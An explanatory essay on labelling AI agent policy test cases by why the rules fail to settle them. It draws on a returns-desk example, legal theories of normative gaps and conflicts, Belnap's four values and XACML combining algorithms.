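# Labelling test cases by why the rules fail to settle them

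## What a coverage label says about a rule set and a case

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things such as look up an order, issue a refund or cancel a booking. Companies usually give an agent a written policy, a set of rules in ordinary language about what it must, may and must not do. Researchers use test cases to check whether the agent follows these rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) divides a test case into three parts: a description with the customer's request, the starting state of the database, and the behaviour the testers expect. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to modify a flight reservation, asks about adding travel insurance and later decides to cancel. The expected behaviour includes telling her that she cannot add insurance during a modification.

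The expected response can differ from the one the customer hoped for. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) takes its scenarios from incident reports in fields such as aviation and emergency management. It allows three responses: the agent cooperates, refuses, or escalates the decision to a higher authority. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven responses, including asking the user for a missing fact.

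A coverage label marks whether the rules settle a test case. Testers who write down a single expected response assume that the rules do, which is sometimes false. The simplest coverage label has two values, covered and uncovered. *When Rules Fall Short* (2026), a paper on moderating short videos, uses a label of this type. An AI agent compares each problematic video with written definitions of known issues and decides whether the existing policy already covers it. This label is coarse because "uncovered" gives no reason. A kind label adds the reason: no rule applies (silence), applicable rules clash (conflict), a rule's term is borderline (vague application), or applying a clear rule would defeat its purpose (defeated purpose).

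### Five cases at a returns desk

Suppose that an agent runs the returns desk of a shop under four rules.

- R1: The desk must refund an unused item that the customer returns within 30 days.
- R2: The desk must not refund a used item.
- R3: The desk must refund a defective item that the customer returns within 30 days.
- R4: The desk must not refund an item that the customer returns after 30 days. The purpose of R4 is to stop people keeping goods for a season and then returning them.

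Nothing in the set ranks one rule above another.

In case A, a customer returns an unused kettle on day 10. This is a governed case because R1 requires the refund, no other rule prevents it, and it doesn't defeat any rule's purpose. A test needs some governed cases as controls, because otherwise an agent that declared every case unsettled would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends that tests in general include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

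In case B a customer asks the desk to post an item to a friend. All four rules are about refunds, so none applies. In case C the customer returns a used, defective kettle on day 10, and the agent cannot obey both R2, which forbids the refund, and R3, which requires it.

Case D is a pair of shoes that the customer wore indoors for one evening and returns on day 10. R2 forbids the refund if the shoes count as used, and R1 requires it if they count as unused. Everyone agrees about what happened to the shoes, but whether that makes them "used" remains open. Real shops have this problem too. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return tasks on ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, which calls for items in "unused condition", among other things. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of those tasks disagreed substantially.

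In case E, a customer returns an unused kettle on day 31 because the shop was shut on day 30. R4 plainly applies and forbids the refund. But she is only a day late and has not kept the kettle for a season, so refusing her does nothing for the purpose of R4.

| Case | What the rules yield | Coarse label | Kind label | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused kettle, day 10 | Refund (R1) | Covered | Governed case | None |
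| B: post an item to a friend | Nothing | Uncovered | Rule silence | A new rule |
| C: used, defective kettle, day 10 | Refund (R3) and no refund (R2) | Uncovered | Rule conflict | A ranking of R2 and R3 |
| D: shoes worn for one evening, day 10 | Refund or no refund, depending on "used" | Uncovered | Vague application | A definition of "used" |
| E: unused kettle, day 31, shop shut on day 30 | No refund (R4) | Undecided | Defeated purpose | An exception to R4 |

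The coarse label puts B, C and D in one bin. Where E goes depends on how the annotator understands "covered". An annotator will mark E as covered if they take the word to mean that the rules yield an answer, and as uncovered if they take it to mean that the rules yield an answer the shop would stand behind. Two annotators who agree on every fact and rule could therefore report different numbers of uncovered cases.

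Different cases need different repairs. Defining "used" would not settle case C, since a kettle that has boiled water for ten days is used on any sensible definition. Ranking R3 above R2 would settle C but not the case of the shoes, because the shoes are not defective. A shop that learned only that three of its five cases were uncovered would not know which sentence to add to its rules.

There is some evidence that writing the right sentence changes what agents do. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent in their test a definite rule for each ambiguity, its average score for adherence to the policy, taken over several types of ambiguity, rose by a modest 0.26 on a five-point scale. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the repair is an exception. A retail policy let customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, so a customer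 with a broken chair could not get an identical chair that worked. The paper's clarification permits an identical replacement when the item is defective.

Testers can also repair individual test cases when they should repair the rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test with an airline policy and a retail policy. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it allows flight changes in other cabins and lets every passenger change cabin. It leaves open whether a basic economy passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. The maintainers of the next version, τ³-bench, resolved this task by task without changing the policy. The correct answer now permits the two-step route in one task and forbids it in another, although the same clause applies to both.

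A single sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks, and Anthropic's experience suggests that agents would follow it. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 used the same two-step route and lost points because the scoring expected a refusal. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped doing this once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to modification.

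### The rule text, the case and the agent's answer

A coverage label describes a policy's text in relation to a particular case. People who call a policy "unclear" may be describing this relation, the text alone, or what an agent did with the policy.

Labels based on the text alone mark some wording that causes no trouble in a given case and miss some problems that only a case reveals. A reader could mark "used" in R2 as vague, but the word causes no trouble when a customer returns a kettle in its sealed box. R2 and R3 are each clear, so a reader who checks the rules one at a time will find nothing wrong until somebody returns an item that is both used and defective.

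Two of the benchmark papers build this into their definitions. Borkakoty and colleagues give each policy statement a set of plausible interpretations and each task τ a set of plausible outcomes, B(τ). A task is ambiguous if and only if |B(τ)| ≥ 2. A clause with three readings therefore leaves a task unambiguous if all three lead to the same refund. Choi and colleagues treat a policy as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns "permit" or "deny". They define one such function for the policy as written and another for what the organisation requires. A policy gap is the set of state-action pairs on which the two functions differ.

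Cao's audit shows that a policy can contain loopholes that affect none of its test cases. Cao read an airline policy and a retail policy clause by clause and found 17 loopholes, points where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. Fifteen were in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Only five of the 17 affected any task in the test, and these affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. One of the retail loopholes is a rule that the agent may call the modification tool only "once per order", which leaves unclear whether a failed attempt counts. The software blocks a second change anyway, so no agent can act on the reading that allows another attempt. An annotator of texts would therefore be right to call the retail policy defective, and an annotator of cases would be right to mark none of the retail tasks.

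In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark on moderating posts with images and text, annotators first break the policy into single rules and record how the rules relate to one another. Separately, they record which rules a given post activates.

An agent that hesitates or calls for a manager doesn't necessarily face unclear rules, because rules can require a call to the manager. In the customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the written policy requires the agent to escalate in 34 of 132 cases. If the returns desk had a fifth rule sending every refund above a certain sum to the manager, an agent that escalated such a refund would be following the rules.

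Escalation also depends on how engineers assemble the agent. Sheshanarayana and Magar measured how often agents escalated when the correct response was to cooperate or refuse. The average was 3.79% when a single model answered directly and 28.27% when three specialist models first gave their views on policy, hidden harm and oversight. Both set-ups used the same cases, so the coverage of those cases did not change.

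Agreement among agents is no better a sign of coverage. One airline clause lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer who complains of a delay and wants to change or cancel, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao counts this as a loophole, because "after" may state a condition or just describe the usual order of events. In one task that depends on the clause, three models made four attempts each and all twelve failed, because the models consistently took the strict reading and the reference answer (the response testers count as correct) assumed the lenient one. Their near-unanimity reflects how these models tend to read the clause, which is still ambiguous.

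A grading form can record both whether a rule was violated and how ambiguous the rule is if it has a field for each. *DynaGuard* (2025), a project on models that police conversations, asks its labelling model whether an agent violated a rule and, in a separate field, how ambiguous the rule is in that conversation. The same conduct can then be labelled "not violated" with high ambiguity in one conversation and with low ambiguity in another.

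Case D is a sound test of whether the agent notices a gap in its rules, as long as two experienced shop managers agree that the rules leave the refund open. The managers might well disagree about whether to refund the shoes, so the case looks broken as a test of that decision under the standard in Anthropic's guide, which is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, pass or fail.

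### Missing facts and wrong reference answers

A case can look unsettled because its description leaves out a fact, even when nothing is wrong with the rules. Suppose the description of case A mentioned an unused kettle but not the day of return. R1 would require a refund on day 10 and R4 would forbid one on day 40, so the rules would settle the case once the date was known. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, lists unclear facts alongside conflicting principles and overly broad ones as situations that call for further judgement. This grouping makes sense for an agent in mid-conversation, which may have to stop and ask in all of them, but not for someone repairing a policy, because a missing date doesn't require changing any rule.

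Han and colleagues constructed cases in which the role of each fact is known exactly. A hidden program computes the correct action from a list of factors, such as whether a required fact is missing, whether the user can supply it and whether the request is prohibited. Thirty pairs of cases differ in only one factor, which changes the correct action. Han and colleagues adopted this method after an attempt with real statutes and company policies failed. They had picked some of those earlier items to test the line between answering from the text and calling a tool, but the two commercial models that labelled them chose the tool in only 3 of 348 cases. Han and colleagues concluded that they had imagined a distinction the items did not contain. Anyone who writes a case to illustrate a label and then assigns that label from memory risks the same mistake.

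The agent may also lack a fact that the annotator has. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe an assistant whose user asks it to share an onboarding folder with a colleague. One file, with the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to HR and management, but nothing the assistant can see reveals this. Across 60 such risky cases, each of five models carried out the forbidden action in at least 54. An annotator with the company's full records would label these cases as governed, while one judging by what the agent could see would label them as missing a fact. The annotator therefore has to know whose information counts before assigning a label.

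The remaining source of confusion is the reference answer. If the testers' answer sheet for case A wrongly listed "refuse", an agent that paid the refund would fail even though the rules were not at fault. Such errors are common. A cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline test, described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. The page's reasons for excluding tasks include wrong passenger details in the answer key and keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. It lists underspecified task descriptions as a separate reason.

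Cao distinguishes a wrong reference answer from a defect in the policy by checking whether any reading of the policy allows that answer. If one of several readings allows it, the policy needs tightening or the test should accept more than one answer. If no reading allows it, the testers must correct the reference answer.

One airline task shows why the test is harder to apply than it sounds. The policy gives customers with travel insurance a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons. In the reference answer, the agent cancels flights for insured customers who have other reasons. Cao classifies this as an error in the reference answer. Choi and colleagues take the same answer as evidence of what the airline actually requires and conclude that the written rule is too narrow. Their repair extends the insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances".

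The policy and the task can't settle this dispute, because it is about which document has authority. Cao's reading is the safer default. If the reference answer always takes precedence, every mistake by a tester counts as a gap in the policy, and Princeton's exclusions suggest that there are many such mistakes. Choi and colleagues would need evidence of what the airline wants from somewhere other than the reference answers. Case E at the returns desk would raise the same dispute if its reference answer were "refund", which R4 forbids. The annotator could label that case a defeated purpose rather than a tester's mistake, because the shop wrote down what R4 is for.

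## Cases to which no rule applies

An annotator who suspects that no rule applies to a case has to show that no sentence in the text covers it, whereas one who suspects a vague word or a clash between rules can point to the sentences responsible. The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a method for showing this absence in *Normative Systems* (1971), a book on the logic of legal rules.

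The annotator starts with an action, here paying a refund, and lists the properties that the rules treat as relevant to it. The returns desk has three: whether the item is used, whether it is defective, and whether the customer returns it late (after 30 days). Each property is present or absent, so n properties generate 2ⁿ possible cases, here eight. The annotator then looks up the solution that the rules attach to each case: the desk must refund, must not refund, or may do either. *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (Rodríguez, 1999) gives a simplified definition of a normative gap as a possible case to which the rules attach no solution.

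| Used | Defective | Late | With R1 to R4 | Without R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No refund (R2, R4) | No refund (R4) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Conflict (R2, R3) | Refund (R3) |
| Yes | No | Yes | No refund (R2, R4) | No refund (R4) |
| Yes | No | No | No refund (R2) | Silence |
| No | Yes | Yes | No refund (R4) | No refund (R4) |
| No | Yes | No | Refund (R1, R3) | Refund (R1, R3) |
| No | No | Yes | No refund (R4) | No refund (R4) |
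| No | No | No | Refund (R1) | Refund (R1) |

The four rules conflict on one case, a used and defective item returned on time, and leave no case silent. If the shop deletes R2 to remove the conflict, R3 settles that case, but no rule applies to a used, non-defective item returned on time, because only R2 did. A silent case has replaced a conflicting one, so a count using the coarse label would not change.

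Two rules are enough to produce both a conflict and a gap. In an example from *Legal Gaps* (Chiassoni, 2021), citizens must pay an income tax and farmers must not. Both rules apply to citizens who farm, and neither applies to people who are neither citizens nor farmers. But no case can have both defects with respect to the same action. Ratti and Rodríguez derive this from the definitions in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*. A rule set is inconsistent about an action if it contains both a prohibition and a permission of it, and incomplete if it contains neither. One conversation may still need both labels. If a customer returns a used, defective kettle and then asks the desk to post a parcel, the rules conflict about the refund and no rule covers the parcel.

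A rule can permit not doing something without settling whether doing it is also permitted. If the shop replaced R2 with "The desk need not refund a used item", the desk could refuse a refund for a used kettle without defects on day 10, but no rule would determine whether it could also pay one. Alchourrón and Bulygin count only solutions that settle both doing the action and not doing it, so the case is still a gap by their definition. A manager who writes "need not" probably means that the desk may do either, and should write that.

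Each row of the table is a type of case, but a test case describes a particular event, which the annotator has to place in a row. Sometimes the annotator can't do this because the description omits the date, or because nobody can tell whether shoes worn for one evening are used. Sucar explains in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho* that Alchourrón and Bulygin call the first problem a gap of knowledge and the second a gap of recognition. They correspond to a missing fact and to vague application, so neither is rule silence.

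*Normative Systems* illustrates the method with a real gap, which Navarro (2018) retells in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*. Someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third person, and the owner wants it back. Two articles of the old Argentine Civil Code covered this problem, and three properties were relevant: whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether the present holder did, and whether the holder gave something in return. Lawyers thought the holder had a duty to return the land in seven of the eight possible cases. The articles gave no solution for the case in which all three properties are present. Two well-known Argentine lawyers disagreed about that case. Allende thought the holder had no duty to return the land, and Molinario thought the holder did.

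Alchourrón and Bulygin noted that a gap in two articles need not be a gap in the whole Code, because another article might supply the answer. An agent's instructions may likewise be spread over a policy, a handbook and the descriptions of its tools. An annotator who has read only the policy can't conclude from a gap there that the instructions as a whole have one.

### Gaps and matters the rules never addressed

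Case B, in which a customer asks the desk to post an item to a friend, is missing from the table because all eight rows are about refunds. Sucar distinguishes a complete rule set, which has a solution for every case that its own relevant properties generate, from a closed one, which has a solution for every possible case. R1 to R4 are complete, since every row has a solution (the conflicting row has two), but they are not closed, since they have no solution for Case B.

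Case B would not count as a gap in traditional legal theory. According to Navarro (2020), in *Lagunas en el Derecho y casos irrelevantes*, the term is reserved for cases that lawmakers tried to regulate and failed to solve, and the rest are treated as irrelevant. In an example from his earlier paper, a man's neighbour demands that he paint his car in a colour the neighbour likes. A judge can reject the demand without any special rule, but if the man has sold the neighbour the car under a contract that specifies the colour, the judge has to enforce the contract. No law regulates the colour of the car in either version. The same could happen at the returns desk if the shop had promised this customer free postage, so an annotator should check for promises before labelling a request irrelevant.

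Theorists disagree about which unregulated cases count as gaps. The legal philosopher Juan Ruiz Manero counts one as a gap only if the principles behind the law, weighed together, require a rule making the action obligatory or forbidden. Navarro objects that this makes the existence of a gap depend on the right way to fill it. If Allende was right and the holder has no duty to return the land, Ruiz Manero would have to say that the case was never a gap. But the two articles provide no solution for it, whichever lawyer was right.

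Navarro prefers to define a gap by what the lawmakers themselves treated as relevant. A gap can then arise only for an action they chose to regulate, in circumstances they chose to distinguish. This suits annotation, because an annotator can find the action and the properties in the text without deciding what a good rule would be. Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, concedes that a definition of this kind leaves out matters that nobody regulated but that lawyers consider serious. For example, a customer might tell the returns desk that her kettle gave her an electric shock and ask it to warn other buyers. No row of the table concerns warnings, so there is no gap under this definition, but the shop would certainly want to know that its rules don't cover them.

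The label "rule silence" should therefore include both situations, with a second field for whether the case is an empty row or an unaddressed matter. Without that field, a count of silent cases means little. A rule set without a closure rule leaves an unlimited number of actions unregulated, so a tester could raise the count at will by inventing requests about parking or gift wrap. Empty rows are limited, here to eight at most. They are probably also the harder test for an agent, because it may wrongly apply a rule meant for a similar case.

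Even this field depends on a convention about which rows belong in the table. Chiassoni shows this with the two tax rules. People who are neither citizens nor farmers are a gap if the absence of a property counts as relevant, but not if a case must have at least one property that the rules mention, because they then fall outside the subject. The empty row at the returns desk is a gap under either convention, because the used kettle on day 10 has the property "within 30 days", which R1 and R3 mention.

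### Whether silence amounts to permission

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher, held that gaps of this kind are impossible. He argued that a legal order permits whatever it does not forbid, so every action is either forbidden or permitted. On this view a judge always has law to apply, and dismisses the claim if no rule obliges the defendant to do what the claimant demands. Someone could argue in the same way that R1 to R4 settle case B, because they do not forbid posting parcels.

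Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permitted" has two meanings here. Let S be a rule set and p an action.

- S weakly permits p if S contains no rule that forbids p.
- S strongly permits p if S contains a rule that permits p.

If Kelsen means weak permission, his first premise is true by definition, but his conclusion then means only that S either contains a prohibition of p or does not, which is compatible with any number of gaps. If he means strong permission, the conclusion would exclude gaps, but the premise is false of any set that contains neither a prohibition nor a permission of some action. Rule-makers can make it true only by adding a closure rule such as "whatever is not forbidden is allowed", and some do. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, cites Article 19 of Argentina's constitution as an example, and notes that modern criminal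 law usually has its own closure rule, that there is no crime without a law. He sees no reason to presume that every legal system has a closure rule.

Weak permission is not enough to settle the case of the used kettle on day 10 after the shop has deleted R2. No rule forbids or requires the refund, so the desk has weak permission both to pay it and to refuse it. An agent that treated weak permission as an answer could justify either response. Ratti and Rodríguez prove that weak and strong permission coincide exactly when the rule set is consistent and complete about the action, so nobody can use the equivalence to show that a set is complete.

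Joseph Raz, in "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps" (1979), accepted some gaps and rejected others. On his account, the law gives a complete answer if it conclusively requires an action or conclusively permits a person not to do it. Vague terms and unresolved conflicts can prevent this, leaving judges with discretion. Endicott's *Raz on Gaps* discusses a third source of gaps on Raz's list, laws that appeal to moral considerations. A rule that the desk must refund "where fairness demands it" would be an example, though an annotator should not label cases under it silence, because a rule applies.

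Raz denied that the law has a gap wherever no rule applies. If there is no conclusive legal reason to do something, he argued, the law conclusively permits not doing it. This follows from the meaning of the terms, so no one has to enact it. A person who claims a service to which no law entitles him therefore loses. In Case B, no rule entitles the customer to have her parcel posted, so on Raz's view the desk may decline and the law has no gap.

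Navarro objects that a principle that is true by definition cannot decide a dispute, just as "it is raining or it is not" doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. He also objects that a duty to dismiss unsupported claims would have to come from a statute or some other social source, not from the meaning of "permitted". Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, accuses Raz of assuming what he sets out to prove. Moreso, Navarro and Redondo (2001), in *Sobre la lógica de las lagunas en el derecho*, argue that the equivalence Raz uses to deny that silence creates gaps also implies that every legal question has a complete answer. That would rule out the gaps from vagueness and conflict that he accepts. They think Raz can keep those gaps if some statements about legal reasons are neither true nor false, but he would have to reformulate his theses.

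Ruiz Manero and another legal philosopher, Bayón, give up the claim of logical necessity. According to Barca, they hold that every legal system in their own cultural sphere happens to contain a rule, enacted or customary, that obliges judges to dismiss claims about unregulated conduct. Alchourrón and Bulygin disagreed. They thought a judge who meets a gap must decide the case but may decide it either way. This version of the dispute is the useful one for annotators because it depends on whether a particular rule exists. A court may have such a rule by long custom, but for an agent, the annotator has to look for it in the instructions.

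### Default instructions for agents

Suppose the shop adds the sentence "Refuse any request that these rules do not cover." The desk must then decline to post the parcel in case B. If the shop has also deleted R2, the desk must refuse the request about the used kettle on day 10 too. The new sentence is a closure rule, and while it is in force, no request can be a case of rule silence. It doesn't settle case C, because the problem there is that two rules cover the request.

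Filling the gaps in a set of rules can create a different problem. The legal scholar Tony Honoré, whom Navarro quotes, feared that gap-filling rules would produce a "complete but inflexible system". If a customer feels faint and asks the desk to call an ambulance, the shop's new default clearly requires a refusal. No manager wants that, so the annotator should consider the label "defeated purpose". A shop that adds such a default may therefore eliminate its silent cases without serving its customers any better.

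The rule "Whatever is not forbidden is allowed" would also close the set, but it would allow the desk either to post the parcel or to decline. A test of this case would then have to accept both responses.

The rule "Hand over to a manager what you cannot handle" works more like the judge's duty to dismiss. It determines the agent's next step but doesn't decide the request, so the manager who receives case B still finds no rule about parcels. An annotator should record both that no rule settles whether the desk posts the parcel and that one rule settles what the agent does next. If annotators recorded only the second fact, every silent case would be labelled as governed, and the test could no longer measure whether agents notice when the rules are silent. A handover is still good evidence that the agent noticed, because it has to see that no other rule applies before it can apply this one,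 unless the agent also hands over governed cases.

The wording of a handover default can itself be ambiguous. "Cannot handle" may mean that no rule covers the request or that the agent lacks the necessary tool. If the agent at the returns desk can print postage labels, case B triggers the default on the first reading but not on the second.

### Testing a case for silence

An annotator can test for rule silence in four steps.

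1. Name the action in question and the full set of rules that bind the agent.
2. Place the case among the possible cases that the rules distinguish. If a missing fact or a borderline term prevents this, use the label for that problem instead.
3. Try to cite a rule that requires the action, forbids it or leaves it to the agent's choice. A closure rule counts. A handover instruction does not, because it settles only who decides. If there is no rule to cite, the label is "rule silence".
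4. Record whether the case is an empty row or an unaddressed matter, and whether a handover instruction applies.

The third step is difficult when a rule mentions one group and omits another. Chiassoni imagines a law that gives mothers a right to paid parental leave and doesn't mention fathers. A father who applies could argue by analogy that he has the same right, and his opponent could argue that the law would have mentioned fathers if it included them. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought that a true gap is one like this, with two opposite ways to fill it and no rule for choosing between them. But if judges read the law as "mothers and only mothers", there is no gap, because the law denies fathers the leave, perhaps unjustly.

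The used kettle on day 10, with R2 deleted, raises the same problem. R1 requires refunds for unused items, but this does not imply that used items get none. If R1 meant "only unused items", it would forbid the refund that R3 requires for a used and defective kettle, restoring the conflict that the shop removed. An annotator could avoid this by reading R1 and R3 together as a full list of the refunds the desk may pay, but that would add a closure rule that the shop did not write. Unless the text contains a word such as "only", the case is silent.

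The other hard example restores R2, which forbids a refund, and the owner of the used kettle asks for a voucher of the same value instead of money. If a voucher is a kind of refund, R2 applies and the desk must decline. If it plainly is not, no rule applies and the case is silent. If the shop's staff cannot say whether "refund" includes vouchers, the label is "vague application". Before choosing a label, the annotator should find out how the shop uses the word, for instance by checking whether its refund form offers a voucher as a method of payment.

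## Cases in which applicable rules conflict

In case C, a customer returns a used, defective kettle on day 10, and the applicable rules give two conflicting answers to whether the desk should pay a refund. An annotator can describe such a conflict exactly by asking a single question about the case and collecting every answer that an applicable rule gives. These answers form the case's answer set.

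- If the set is empty, the case is one of rule silence.
- If it contains one answer, the case is governed, as long as that answer also serves the purpose of the rules.
- If it contains incompatible answers and nothing in the rules ranks one above another, the case is a rule conflict.

The answer set of case C is {refund, no refund}, because R3 requires a refund and R2 forbids it. A case can fall under several rules without conflict. An unused, defective kettle on day 10 falls under R1 and R3, but both require a refund, so the answer set is {refund}.

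Doubt about which rule applies is also different from a conflict between rules. In case D, whichever way "used" is read, the rules give only one answer about the shoes. If two receipts show different dates for the same kettle, the contradiction is in the facts, and the annotator should record it separately.

### Contradictions, circumstances and permissions

R2 and R3 contradict each other because one forbids the action that the other requires. A reader can find this conflict before any customer arrives by comparing the rules' conditions, and the eight-row table of possible cases shows it.

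Other conflicts depend on circumstances. Goble (2013), in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, defines a normative conflict as a situation in which an agent ought to do several things, each possible, but cannot do them all. His example is Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon and also ought to attend a committee meeting then. Suppose the returns desk had to pay every refund on the day of the request, but must not pay more than £100 without a manager's signature. The desk can obey both rules on most days, but not if the manager is ill when a customer returns a £150 coffee machine. This conflict would not show up in the table, because none of the table's three properties concerns the manager.

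Goble's condition that each action be possible on its own helps an annotator distinguish conflicts between rules from cases where one rule requires something impossible. If the till is broken and the desk cannot pay anyone, a rule that requires payment cannot be followed, however the rules are ranked.

Conflicts that involve permissions are harder to classify. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the desk may refund any item to a regular customer, and a regular customer brings back a used toaster. R2 forbids the refund. An agent that refuses it obeys both rules, because a permission requires nothing. But Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, count a permission and a prohibition of the same action as a normative conflict, and so does the definition of inconsistency that Ratti and Rodríguez use.

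Hansson, in *The Varieties of Permission*, points out that permissions can override prohibitions, and that legal systems that value freedom depend on this. If annotators always let the prohibition win, the shop's new permission would have no effect for regular customers with used items. The annotator should therefore use the label "rule conflict" here too, but note that one of the rules is a permission, because the agent can refuse the toaster without breaking a rule, while in case C it breaks one whatever it does.

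Some pairs of rules only appear to conflict. Suppose the desk must not refund late items, and must record any late refund it pays by mistake. The second rule applies only after somebody has broken the first, and the desk can comply with both by never paying a late refund. Logicians call a rule like the second a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### When a ranking rule settles the clash

If the shop adds the sentence "R3 takes priority over R2", the desk must refund the kettle in case C. R2 still applies, but R3 overrides it, so the annotator removes R2's answer from the set, leaving {refund}. The case is now governed, so an agent that calls it unsettled has missed a rule, and the shop doesn't need to change its rules any further to settle it.

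A case in which a ranking of the rules resolves the conflict is harder than case A, so the annotator should mark it as "governed by ranking". It is a useful control because it tests whether an agent that reports conflicts also checks for a rule that resolves them. Van der Torre and Tan likewise distinguish an overridden rule from one in an unresolved conflict in their logic of obligations.

Lawyers traditionally resolve such conflicts with three ranking rules, which favour the more specific rule, the later rule and the rule from the higher authority. Specificity doesn't settle case C. Some used items are not defective and some defective items are not used, so neither R2 nor R3 is a special case of the other. Specificity would settle a conflict between R2 and a rule that the desk must refund a used kettle returned within a week, because every used kettle is a used item.

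A policy might not say that a more specific rule overrides a more general one. Annotators can reasonably assume this when every case covered by one rule is also covered by the other, since the narrower rule would otherwise never have any effect. They have less reason to assume that later rules override earlier ones, because an agent usually receives its policy as one undated document. The annotation guide should list the ranking rules that annotators may assume, or two annotators will label the same conflict differently.

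The rules for ranking other rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop wrote the rule about used kettles in January and R2 in June. The January rule could prevail because it is more specific, or the June rule because it is later. As in Chiassoni's example of a father who applies for parental leave, there is no rule for choosing between the two resolutions. The case remains a rule conflict until the shop says which ranking rule prevails.

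A ranking may also leave some pairs of rules unranked. In Glavaničová and Pascucci's logic, some sources of rules outrank others and some cannot be compared. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the ruler of Thebes forbids Antigone to bury her brother, but the gods require it. If the ranking doesn't compare the city's law with divine law, the conflict remains unresolved.

They also distinguish conflicts within one source from conflicts between two. Antigone could fully obey either source by ignoring the other, and ranking one above the other would settle every conflict between them. No one can fully obey a source that contradicts itself, so its author has to change a rule or add a way to rank its rules. If annotators record which document each rule comes from, the company can tell which fix it needs.

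Sometimes the ranking itself contains a borderline term. The shop might write "Safety rules take priority over other rules" without saying whether R3, which concerns defective items, is a safety rule. The label should still be "rule conflict", with "unclear ranking" as the reason, because R2 and R3 give opposite answers whatever "safety rule" means. Ranking R2 and R3 directly would settle the case without defining "safety rule".

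### Belnap's four values

The simplest formal scheme that distinguishes silence from conflict comes from the American logician Nuel Belnap. *How a Computer Should Think* (1977) is about a computer that answers questions using what several sources have told it. The sources may disagree, and they never mention some questions. For any yes-or-no question, the computer has been told neither answer, only yes, only no, or both, which correspond to the four subsets of {yes, no}.

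Bruns and Huth's *Access Control via Belnap Logic* applies the scheme to rules about who may use a computer system. Each basic rule gives its answer only when its condition holds. One way to combine rules is to pool their answers. The following table shows the pooled answers for the returns desk, where "yes" means a refund.

| Case | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused kettle, day 10 | Yes | – | – | – | Only yes |
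| B: post an item to a friend | – | – | – | – | Neither |
| C: used, defective kettle, day 10 | – | No | Yes | – | Both |
| E: unused kettle, day 31 | – | – | – | No | Only no |

Bruns and Huth order the values by how much information they contain. "Neither" is at the bottom, "only yes" and "only no" are in the middle, and "both" is at the top. Adding another rule can move a case up this order but never down. This is why silence and conflict need different repairs. A new rule can move case B from "neither" to "only yes", but case C stays at "both" however many ordinary rules the shop adds.

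The scheme has limits as a set of labels. Case E gets the same value as an ordinary late return, so the four values can't show when applying a rule would defeat its purpose. They also have no place for case D, because the calculation assumes that each rule's condition plainly holds or plainly fails. A rule that leaves the choice to desk staff would need a third answer besides yes and no.

"Neither" and "both" are worth keeping separate, even though the agent has no clear instruction in either case. Glavaničová and Pascucci criticise an earlier logic by Kulicki and Trypuz for treating actions that are both obligatory and forbidden as neutral, like actions that are neither, even though it gives them a separate value. In their counterexample, Richard may walk through the centre of Bayreuth or not, as he likes. But if he has promised his friends to be in the centre at 3 p.m. and his supervisor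 to be at the university at the same time, his choice is no longer neutral. Calling it neutral would hide his reason to avoid such promises in future.

### Silence and conflict in access-control software

Engineers met the same problem when they wrote software that decides who may open a file or enter a system. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a widely known standard for access policies, defines four possible results for each request. "Permit" and "Deny" are clear answers. "NotApplicable" means no policy matched the request, which corresponds to silence. "Indeterminate" means the software could not reach a decision.

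Despite its name, Indeterminate is a poor match for Belnap's "both", because it usually indicates an error or a missing fact. Suppose a request describes an unused kettle but gives no date. If the policy marks the date as required, the result is Indeterminate, and the software can name the missing date so that the requester can supply it. If the policy keeps the standard's default setting, every condition that mentions the date fails to match. None of the four rules then applies, and the result is NotApplicable, the same result as for a case that no rule covers.

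Every XACML policy names a combining algorithm, a procedure for turning the results of several rules into one, and this usually removes conflicts before the software reports a result. The table below treats a refund as something to permit or deny and shows the result under six of these algorithms. It assumes the shop lists R1 to R4 in order and, for "only-one-applicable", writes each rule as a separate policy.

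| Combining algorithm | Case B: no rule applies | Case C: R2 denies, R3 permits | Unused, defective kettle, day 10: R1 and R3 permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
| Only-one-applicable | NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
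| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

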